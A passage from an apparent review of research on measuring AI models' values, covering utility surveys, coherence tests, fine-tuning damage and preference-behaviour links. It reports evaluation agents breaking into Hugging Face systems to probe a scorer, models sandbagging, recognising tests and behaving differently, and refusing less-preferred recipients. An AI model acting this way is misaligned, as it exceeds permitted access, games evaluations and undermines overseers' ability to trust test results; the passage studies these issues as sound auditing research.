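For ordinary behaviour, self-description looks much less reliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models on nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to a user's pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They asked each model to predict how often it would show each behaviour in different situations, then to predict the same for capable AI systems in general. The table gives the average correlation between each set of predictions and the model's actual behaviour.

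| Information in the question | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models could predict to some extent how AI assistants behave, but they apparently had no additional information about themselves. The average of other models' measured behaviour had a correlation of 0.53 with a model's own behaviour, without asking that model anything. For harmful behaviours, models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. Larger models were no better at identifying how their own behaviour differed from that of other models.

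These findings are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues. A planted preference for low ceilings comes from many consistent examples of one choice, which may be enough to make the model describe itself as having that preference. How often a model gives in to pushback on chemistry questions, however, depends on training that never treated this tendency as a single trait. Unplanned objectives are probably more like this tendency than like the planted preference.

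False alarms are another problem that can go unnoticed when a benchmark includes only models with a planted objective. In Shenoy and colleagues' test on the two sandbagging models, the adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that weren't sandbagging. If one model in twenty sandbagged, a single such claim would raise the probability that a given model was sandbagging from 5% to only about 10%. More answers from the same model would help less than they seem to, because some models that aren't sandbagging may be consistently prone to such claims.

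An investigator can also report a real change but miss the one that matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a Gemma model with a version tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Two methods for describing the differences missed this assumption and instead reported side effects of the tuning. The same methods found previously undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini. Nobody had planted a change in Gemini to check the descriptions against, but an outsider could still test a description by using it to predict which release wrote each answer in a new set.

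## Evidence from surveys that make models choose between outcomes

Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own ordinary behaviour badly, so asking a chatbot what it values may not reveal much. An investigator can instead ask it to make thousands of small choices, then work out what pattern they follow. This method doesn't require the model to describe itself or the investigator to have a hypothesis about what the tuning changed.

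### Turning choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 18 open and 5 proprietary chat models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt showed two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model was told to reply with one letter. This format, which leaves no room for "neither" or "it depends", is called forced choice. For most experiments, they repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the two outcomes, because a model may favour whichever comes first, and combined the answers from both orders.

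They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome $x$ as an independent random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and assumes that a model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. To predict the choice between $x$ and $y$, we divide the gap between their means by the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws:

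$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model then chooses $x$ with probability $P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the mean for $x$ is 1 higher than the mean for $y$ and both variances are 1, $z$ is 0.71 and the predicted probability of choosing $x$ is 76%. If both variances are 4, it drops to 64%. The Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models gives 73% for the same difference in means, but it has no variances, so it can't represent an outcome that gets unusually inconsistent answers.

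Only the differences between utilities matter, as with a reward model's scores. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change any prediction.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. The researchers therefore used an algorithm that starts with random pairs, fits the utilities, and then favours pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have rarely been compared.

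They tested the fit by checking how often the utilities correctly predicted which of two outcomes a model preferred in choices left out of the fitting. This is the nearest equivalent in a survey to held-out log loss, and anyone who can query the model can repeat it. It is cruder, because it ignores the strength of each preference. The utilities could be equally accurate for a model that splits 55–45 on every pair and one that splits 95–5. The formula yields probabilities, so log loss would have been easy to compute too. On pairs where a model really splits 76–24, the lowest possible loss is 0.80 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing at even odds.

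The held-out choices involve the same 500 outcomes, which the researchers selected. All the data are stated choices about described outcomes. The prompt makes it obvious that the question is about preferences, and the answer has no consequences, so showing that these preferences predict what a model does requires separate evidence.

### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, gave more coherent answers. These models were more consistent about each pair, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. They also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

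The utilities of more capable models also fit expected utility theory more closely. A model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, was closer to the average of its utilities for the two results. The same held when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of "a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028" was close to the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning, weighted by each candidate's chances.

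The models' activations also provided some evidence. The researchers trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of a model's activations, to predict the model's utility for an outcome from the activations produced by reading that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes explained choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. The results show that the larger models have a stable ranking, which wasn't obvious in advance, but they show less about what the ranking is based on. A program that scored each description by how pleasant its words were, and always picked the higher-scoring one, would have almost no cycles in its choices and would be very easy to predict. But it wouldn't have stable values, since rewording a description could reverse its choice. The probes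 don't rule out that the models work this way, because a pleasantness score could also be present in their activations.

The survey also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because it covered only chat models. The utilities of different developers' models became more alike as capability rose, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. Testing this explanation would require surveying each model's pretrained version as well.

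### Lives, politics and self-preservation

The best-known findings are exchange rates between lives. The researchers asked about different quantities of the same good, such as the lives of $N$ people from a given country, and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Mazeika and colleagues then calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life roughly ten Christians' lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

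These ratios may sound more extreme than the choices behind them. If two goods have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$, so a small difference in utility becomes a large ratio when the slope is shallow. Suppose, with invented slopes, that the variances are 1. A ten-to-one rate then means that the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time if the slope is 1, but 63% of the time if the slope is 0.2. A 63% preference would still be a disturbing bias, but "willing to trade ten lives for one" is a poor description of it. A shallow slope would also magnify small errors in the fitted utilities.

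To study political values, the researchers elicited the models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals and compared them with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, which they simulated with Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the models clustered together, which the paper describes as consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning bias. The comparison with politicians depends on how accurately Llama simulated their views.

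More capable models gave lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gains coercive power. They were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences, particularly their strongest ones, had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

They also tried to change the utilities. Llama 3.3 70B played panels of six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and the panels voted on thousands of pairs of outcomes. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the vote shares. The main part of the loss was

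$$-p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

where $p$ is the share of the panel that voted for A. This is log loss with published vote shares as the target, so it is about as transparent as a fine-tuning objective can be. The tuned model agreed with the panel's majority on 90.6% of held-out questions, up from 73.2%. But both the training and the test used the A-or-B format, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to answer a survey differently. The paper's evidence of wider change is that the model's political bias on the policy survey visibly fell.

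### Testing preferences on graded outcomes

Philosophers have objected that utility functions are easy to construct. If an agent ranks a finite list of outcomes without cycles, we can always assign numbers in the same order, and the numbers add no information to the ranking. A similar objection applies to implied rewards, since any pair of models has an implied reward. Predicting held-out choices answers part of the objection to utility functions, because utilities fitted to pure noise wouldn't predict those choices. But successful prediction doesn't show that the preferences extend to outcomes outside the list.

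Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by changing the outcomes. They reasoned that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the 2025 survey and had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, varying only one property. The property had to change in quality and not just in number, so versions of an outcome about generators would range from a poor generator to an excellent one, not from one generator to five.

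OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited 146 of these seven-step ladders, and 100 passed. The researchers compared each step of those 100 ladders with the same 30 unrelated statements, ten times in each order, which gave 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model. The whole study cost roughly \$2,750 in computing, so outsiders can afford such a survey, and they don't need the weights for most models.

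For each ladder and comparison statement, the result is a curve of seven win rates, $p_1$ to $p_7$, which give how often the model chose each version of the outcome over the statement. A curve passes the strict test if it never falls:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

Each model has 3,000 curves. The table shows the results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4, with step-by-step reasoning off or on. The fourth column gives the chance of reversal at each of the six steps, calculated from the pass rate by assuming that reversals are independent and equally likely at each step.

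| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never reverse (%) | Implied reversals per step (%) | Curves with a significant trend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3 | 20 | 86.1 |
| Nano | On | 58.2 | 9 | 76.8 |
| Mini | Off | 54.1 | 10 | 82.3 |
| Mini | On | 74.3 | 5 | 70.0 |
| Standard | Off | 41.3 | 14 | 77.2 |
| Standard | On | 58.6 | 9 | 66.3 |

The average pass rate across all 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest, at 80.1%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, that coherence doesn't grow with scale, and that reasoning matters more than size.

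The evidence on reasoning is strong only for GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 4.1 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and 2.1 points for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, and lowered it by 8.8 points for GLM-4.5.

The evidence on scale is also mixed. Mini did better than the standard model on the ladders, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But when the researchers asked models to choose directly between two versions of the same outcome, accuracy rose with size throughout the GPT-5.4 family, from 95.8% to 98.4% to 99.0% without reasoning. This test is closer to what Mazeika and colleagues measured, and the result agrees with their finding. The study doesn't repeat their tests for cycles or held-out fit on the newer models.

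The direct comparisons also help to address the worry that faulty steps in the ladders caused the reversals. In one part of the audit, GPT-5.5 looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property, and only 9 of the 146 ladders were clearly free of them. The researchers removed the 22 worst ladders and kept the 115 inconclusive ones as eligible, so at least 91 of the final 100 had some step that the audit didn't clear. But if faulty steps caused the reversals, models should also have disagreed with the intended order when they saw two versions side by side. The standard GPT-5.4 disagreed in only 1% of direct comparisons. Even if all those disagreements involved neighbouring versions, it would have disagreed on 3.5% of neighbouring pairs, well below the 14% in the table.

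### Whether the strict test is too severe

Seven win rates in random order would pass the test about once in 5,000 attempts (ignoring ties), so even Nano's 25.3% is far above chance. A curve with one tiny dip fails just as a chaotic one does. When a model has no preference between two neighbouring versions, chance variation will often produce such a dip. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be unable to distinguish some steps. They define a resampling check that would help separate chance dips from real reversals, but they don't include it in their results tables.

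The researchers also report three less strict measures. The closest-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 93% of the variation in win rates on average. The test for a trend was significant for 77.2% of curves. The third measure predicts held-out choices from a ladder's step number and the identity of the comparison statement. Given one trial where the model chose the ladder's outcome and one where it didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the step numbers.

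All three support the view that models respond to improvements in an outcome, usually in the right direction. The trend test's result is probably less certain than it appears, because the test treats the 20 trials for each pair as independent. The researchers ran the trials at temperature 0, where a model usually repeats its answer, so ten trials in one order may provide little more information than one.

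Choices that fail the strict test can still fit the Thurstonian model. Suppose the mean utilities are 0 for a comparison statement, 1 for an outcome and 1.2 for an improved version of that outcome, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The original outcome then beats the statement 76% of the time and the improved version beats it only 70% of the time, even though the improved version beats the original 54% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues would count the fall from 76% to 70% as incoherence, while Mazeika and colleagues' method would fit these choices perfectly. The two papers disagree partly because they define coherence differently.

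In another respect, the strict test is too lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of exactly 50% at every step and get a perfect score. Flat curves can be reasonable, since a model shouldn't prefer any version of a kayak to the end of world poverty, but they don't show whether the model tracks improvements. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of curves but had a significant trend on only 58.0%, so at least 22.1% of its curves passed without a significant trend.

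This affects the result on reasoning too. Turning on reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but reduced the share of curves with a significant trend. For Nano, the published figures imply that the share of curves that both passed and had a trend was at least 35.0% with reasoning on and at most 25.3% with it off, so some of its improvement was real. For Mini and the standard model, flatter curves could account for the whole gain. A better score would exclude flat curves and report how many of the rest only rise.

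The comparison that bears most directly on fine-tuning is hard to interpret. The pretrained version of GLM-4.5 passed on 10.1% of curves, while the tuned version passed on 79.5% without reasoning. This gap may not mean that fine-tuning made the preferences far more orderly, because the researchers scored the pretrained model by its probabilities for the two letters. Those are rarely exactly equal, so the pretrained model may have had far fewer of the ties that help other models pass. The paper's explanation is also inconsistent. An appendix says the pretrained model's curves mostly run in the wrong direction, but the results show a significant trend on 87.4% of them, by a test that the same appendix describes as detecting only upward trends.

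The paper also compares pass rates across subjects. Without reasoning, the average was 68% for outcomes about life and species (four ladders), 40% for religion (one ladder) and 38% for personal freedom (three ladders). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. That may be so, but these figures are based on few ladders.

### Wording, order and the missing third option

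If a survey measures values, rephrasing the question shouldn't change the results much. Mazeika and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the survey into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question and replaced the labels A and B with others such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the question after long extracts from software engineering tasks. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions.

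Two wordings of the survey can correlate highly over the whole list and still disagree on close choices. The outcomes run from an asteroid strike to half a million dollars, and almost any wording will put those two in the same order. If utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across the list and each wording adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, two wordings will correlate at 0.96. But when the true utilities of two outcomes differ by only 0.2, a given wording will reverse their order 24% of the time. The controversial findings, such as the ranking of nationalities, may depend on gaps of this size.

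All these variations also address the model as the usual assistant. When the researchers added one sentence at the start of the prompt telling a model to be a particular politician, its utilities changed drastically. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. This fits the hypothesis that fine-tuning selects one persona from many, in which case the survey measures that persona's preferences.

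The order of the options also affects the answers. When the models had no clear preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow the models to do so directly. In support, they found that the utilities predicted held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split.

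That improvement would also occur if the models were simply biased towards one letter, because averaging removes most of the bias from the data whatever its origin. The difference matters for weak preferences. Suppose that a model would choose $x$ over $y$ 62% of the time if position had no effect, which is $\Phi(0.3)$ in the Thurstonian formula. If a strong bias towards "A" adds 2 to the number in brackets when $x$ is labelled A and subtracts 2 when $x$ is labelled B, the model picks $x$ 99% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference even though the model prefers $x$.

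Varying how good one outcome is could help distinguish these explanations. A model that is indifferent between two outcomes should start choosing one of them once that outcome is noticeably improved. If the model still answers "A" in both orders after a large improvement, either the bias is overwhelming its preferences or it has no settled way to compare the two outcomes. Forced choice can't reveal the lack of a comparison directly, because every answer is counted as a preference. Adding a "no preference" option would be a simple check, though a chatbot trained to be cautious might choose it even when its other answers show a clear ranking.

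### Using the survey to measure damage from fine-tuning

Some researchers now use these surveys to check whether fine-tuning has disturbed a model, without trying to identify its values. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, do this for models trained on synthetic documents, the method that AuditBench used to plant hidden behaviours in half of its models. They ask for pairwise choices over a fixed set of 500 items, fit Thurstonian utilities and compute a score called μ-decisiveness:

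$$D = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\lvert 2P(x\succ y) - 1\rvert\,\right]$$

A pair that splits 50–50 contributes 0, one that splits 76–24 contributes 0.52, and a unanimous one contributes 1. The reasoning is that new training may legitimately change what a model prefers, but it shouldn't weaken all its preferences.

The paper compares two ways of planting a behaviour. The usual way is to train the finished chat model on the documents. The alternative, which the researchers call grafting, is to train the pretrained model on the same documents and then add the resulting change in weights to the chat model. The table gives μ-decisiveness multiplied by 100. The Qwen and Llama figures are averages over four planted behaviours from AuditBench, and the DeepSeek figures come from a single training run with one behaviour.

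| Model | Before | After training the chat model | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

If every pair were equally decisive, Llama's fall from 84.8 to 41.6 would correspond to a change from 92–8 splits to 71–29. Standard tests showed little of this damage, as Llama's average score for capability and tool use fell only from 78.6 to 72.7. Teaching Qwen five false facts similarly reduced its decisiveness to 30.6. Arcadia Alignment's *your model organisms might be fried* claims that fine-tuning commonly has this effect. It is an informal note on two or three weeks of exploratory work, but these results are consistent with its claim.

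These results are another reason not to treat models with planted objectives as typical chatbots. If planting an objective halves the strength of a model's other preferences, an auditor may be looking at a model with one strong new habit and unusually weak tendencies elsewhere. But grafting's advantage may come partly from planting the behaviour less firmly. On Llama, the grafted models scored 42.5 out of 100 for showing the behaviour, compared with 74.6 for the usual method and 27.2 for the original model. On DeepSeek, though, the two methods produced similar levels of the behaviour, and grafting still did less damage.

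Decisiveness measures only the strength of a model's preferences, so a model that reversed every preference would keep the same score. A lower score could mean that a model has become indifferent, that its answers have become noisier, or that it now favours one answer letter. The score can also fall when other results improve. Nutter and colleagues grafted training on constitutional documents, which describe how a model should behave, onto a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The model's average score on alignment tests rose from 93 to 98, while its decisiveness fell from 62 to 54.

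The same measurements suggest that ordinary fine-tuning strongly affects how decisive a model is. Qwen's own post-training produced a score of 65.3. The researchers also took the pretrained version, trained it further on ordinary web text and then fine-tuned it on 200,000 examples, and the resulting model scored only 18. The fully open OLMo-3-32B comes in two versions fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. The one for following instructions scored 61.3, and the one for extended reasoning scored 33.2. The researchers suspect that the reasoning version's chat format distorted some of their other measurements, so part of this gap may come from how they asked the questions.

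## Evidence from what models do, in tests and in use

Larger models rank outcomes fairly consistently in surveys, but answering "A" or "B" has no consequences. If a ranking works like a goal, it should also affect a model's other behaviour, such as how well it does a job when an outcome it ranks highly depends on the result.

### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven chat models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first surveyed each model on its choices between outcomes and fitted Thurstonian utilities to those choices. Some outcomes were policy proposals, and the others were saving the lives of people from a given country, followers of a given religion or animals of a given species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*,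 a forum post about the experiment, adds that the surveys reproduced some disturbing rankings from earlier work, which placed people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote its entries in pairs, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided. The researchers also tested three other changes to the prompt.

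| Change to the prompt | Wins for the changed version (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome in place of a low-ranked one | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| An added appeal to do the job well | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer in place of "skilled" | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| A harmful outcome in place of none | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal helped in 25 of them. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the appeal's 76.8% win rate to a quality gap of 1.20, and the top of the interval for preferred outcomes to 0.14. If preferred outcomes motivate these models at all, their average effect is probably at most about an eighth of that of asking for good work.

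Zhou and Ackerman also checked several other explanations. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The models could also have written better entries. Those written for a preferred outcome were no better than those written under the ordinary prompt in the effort test, and the appeal easily improved on that prompt.

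They conclude that the preferences models express in surveys don't motivate them the way similar preferences might motivate animals. But even after the researchers removed refusals, models wrote worse entries when winning would fund a harmful cause, which looks like a value affecting performance. The researchers picked these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and the comparison doesn't use the models' own rankings. An aversion that developers deliberately trained might affect a model's work even if its ranking of nationalities doesn't. Some half-hearted refusals may also have got past the filters.

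*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gave models more direct control over an outcome than they have when writing an essay. It asked them for accurate estimates of quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt described a bet in which the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 58% of the time.

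This could reflect the model's own preference or its guess at the user's, because a helpful model could read the bet as a hint about what the user wants. In one variant, the estimate determined only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause, so siding with the user may explain part of the effect.

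The two studies could be reconciled if values affect a model's answer when the answer itself determines the outcome, but rarely make the model work harder. An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues counts against this explanation, because models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had already found that the link depends on the behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, then tested in separate conversations whether the rankings predicted what the models did.

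| Behaviour | Relation to the model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to choose | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing \$100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | More accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
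| Completing multi-step tasks with tools | No significant relation in any model |

The donation advice is weaker evidence of a link to action than its correlations suggest. Which charity a model prefers and which one a user should support are similar questions, and a judgement about which charity does more good could determine both answers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

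The refusals are more informative, because the question gave no reason to treat the recipients differently. The stated reasons for refusing also varied with preference. In three models, 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of recipients described the choice as a personal decision, compared with 96% to 99% of those involving the most-preferred quarter. A user can't detect this pattern from a single refusal.

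On the reading questions, one model's accuracy correlated with its preferences (0.64), but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. Even this tiny effect produced a high correlation because the researchers asked 9,427 questions for each recipient, which removed much of the random variation. The tests with tools used only ten recipients and far fewer tasks, so they could easily have missed an effect this small.

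Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the preferences' weak effects on performance. Training for helpfulness may override the preferences, or the preferences may be learnt associations that are too shallow to affect much behaviour. If the first explanation is right, the preferences could have more influence wherever helpfulness training affects behaviour less.

### When the action is another answer

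Some tests of action only have the model choose between descriptions of actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduced a test called ValueActionLens, which checks whether a model agrees with each of 56 values, such as loyalty or social power, in 132 settings that each combine a country with a topic. The test then has the model choose between two actions for the same setting, one that expresses the value and one that rejects it.

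Shen and colleagues report substantial misalignment, based on average scores from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{2d+m}$$

where $d$ is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value in both parts, and $m$ is the number in which its answers didn't match. The formula leaves out every case where the model accepted the value both times, and these were the great majority. GPT-4o-mini's answers failed to match in only 15.5% of cases. From the published figures, unrelated answers with the same overall rates of agreement would have failed to match about 29% of the time, so its stated values did help predict its choices. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corresponding figures are 19% and 22%, so its stated values told us very little.

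Some mismatches may also come from how the actions were worded. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them, "rather than showing unwavering support for them in every instance". Many people who value loyalty would make the same choice. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* makes the related objection that many earlier studies of models' self-reports measured broad personality traits, which predict particular actions weakly even in people, and didn't match the context of the question to that of the behaviour.

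In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between options and then carry out the one they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than of creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the amount of text to write was the same. This gap was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. If an honest answer would be unwelcome, the chance that a model would choose the question fell from 50% to about 14%, with other features equal.

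People's choices reveal more when they have to do the work they choose, because the work takes effort. It isn't clear that sorting a list is any burden to a model, and the models in this study named their choice before starting the task. Requiring them to do the work adds information only if they would choose differently when the choice is hypothetical. Wang and colleagues also suggest that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. But pretraining could explain some, since people often write about disliking tedious work.

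Choices can reflect beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a model advising a doctor recommends treatment whenever it thinks the chance of disease is above 20%. At that threshold, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment, since 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. If we didn't know the model's probabilities, we couldn't tell whether it often recommended treatment because it gave missed cases a lot of weight or because it believed the disease was common. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore ask models for their probabilities as well as their decisions, then find the costs that best explain the decisions. This form of inverse reinforcement learning requires the stated probabilities to be the ones the model uses. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found only moderate coherence.

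Planning is another possible confound, because a player that cares only about its own total may still give up money now to encourage cooperation later. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using survey answers to predict only the final round of each game, when there is no later round to plan for. The predictions still differed from what the models did. The most consistent difference was in the model's own monetary payoff, while differences in the partner's payoff and in environmental outcomes depended on the game and the model.

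### Values in conversations with users

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Anthropic, examined which values appear in ordinary use, which none of these experiments shows. It used a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about nine tenths of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used a language model to remove mainly factual conversations, which left 308,210. These contained requests that people had actually made, unlike the scenarios in the stress test of published rules.

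To protect users' privacy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than a person read the conversations and gave a short label to each consideration that seemed to guide a response. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 labels, which an algorithm grouped by similarity into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. The most common labels were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

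Less common values depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. The researchers measured these associations with adjusted residuals, which compare how often a value appeared with how often it would appear if value and subject were unrelated. They treat a larger residual as a stronger association, but residuals also grow with the amount of data. A value that appears twice as often as expected has a residual of about 10 if the expected count is 100, and about 20 if it is 400. The residuals therefore show that the associations are real, but ranking the associations by residual is a poor way to compare their strength.

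User requests also affect the totals. When users expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1% of its supportive responses, compared with 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted. When requests involved deception, Claude tended to express values such as honesty and harm prevention. If "honesty" became more common from one month to the next, the model could have changed, or requests for help with deception could have increased. A developer could distinguish these explanations by giving both versions of the model the same user messages.

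The labelling model also affects the results. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's responses because its training emphasised helpfulness. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8% of the time, but that check wouldn't show whether another labeller would have chosen different values that fit equally well. In the job example, the suggestion could also have been labelled "professional growth".

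The labeller's instructions also affect the results. When the researchers asked Claude to list only values that users had stated explicitly, it found some in 45.1% of conversations. When they asked how Claude had responded to users' values, it found such values in 64.3%. Different models may also produce different labels from the same instructions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 20 models labelled features of questions, such as how unwelcome an honest answer would be. Their agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic published the frequency of each value but not the private conversations, so outsiders can't relabel the original sample with another model.

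### Inferring a motive after the event

Investigators sometimes have to explain behaviour that arose outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR examined the agents' transcripts and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them, rather than stealing the answers.

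An inference like this compares the behavior we would expect from different motives. An agent that only wants the answers should stop searching once it has them, while one that wants to understand the scoring should keep examining the scorer even when the answers are available. Transcripts can provide evidence for one motive over the other because they show what the agents looked for, what they wrote about it and how they used what they found.

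But these motives overlap, because an agent might want to understand the scoring only to get a higher score. A single action could then fit both motives. Wanting to understand the scorer would describe what the agent was trying to do at the time, but wanting a high score might better predict what it would do in another evaluation. Investigators could separate the two by repeating the task in a contained copy of the environment with the scoring rules published in full. Agents whose final aim was to understand the rules should lose interest in the scorer, while agents that wanted a higher score might use the published rules to look for other ways to get one.

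The transcripts also contain the agents' own explanations, which may be wrong. Betley and colleagues could switch which side of the threshold led to the good donation and measure how the estimates changed, whereas someone investigating a past incident has only the events that occurred.

### Tests that models recognise and reasoning that misleads

A different weakness of experiments is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on this problem in 2025. They reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

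Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. Tests would measure a rate of 9.8% at the start of such a run and 7.9% at the end. The developer would see rule-breaking fall by about a fifth, although the model's behaviour outside tests hadn't changed. The error would be larger if the model mostly recognised the tests in which it would otherwise be most likely to break the rule.

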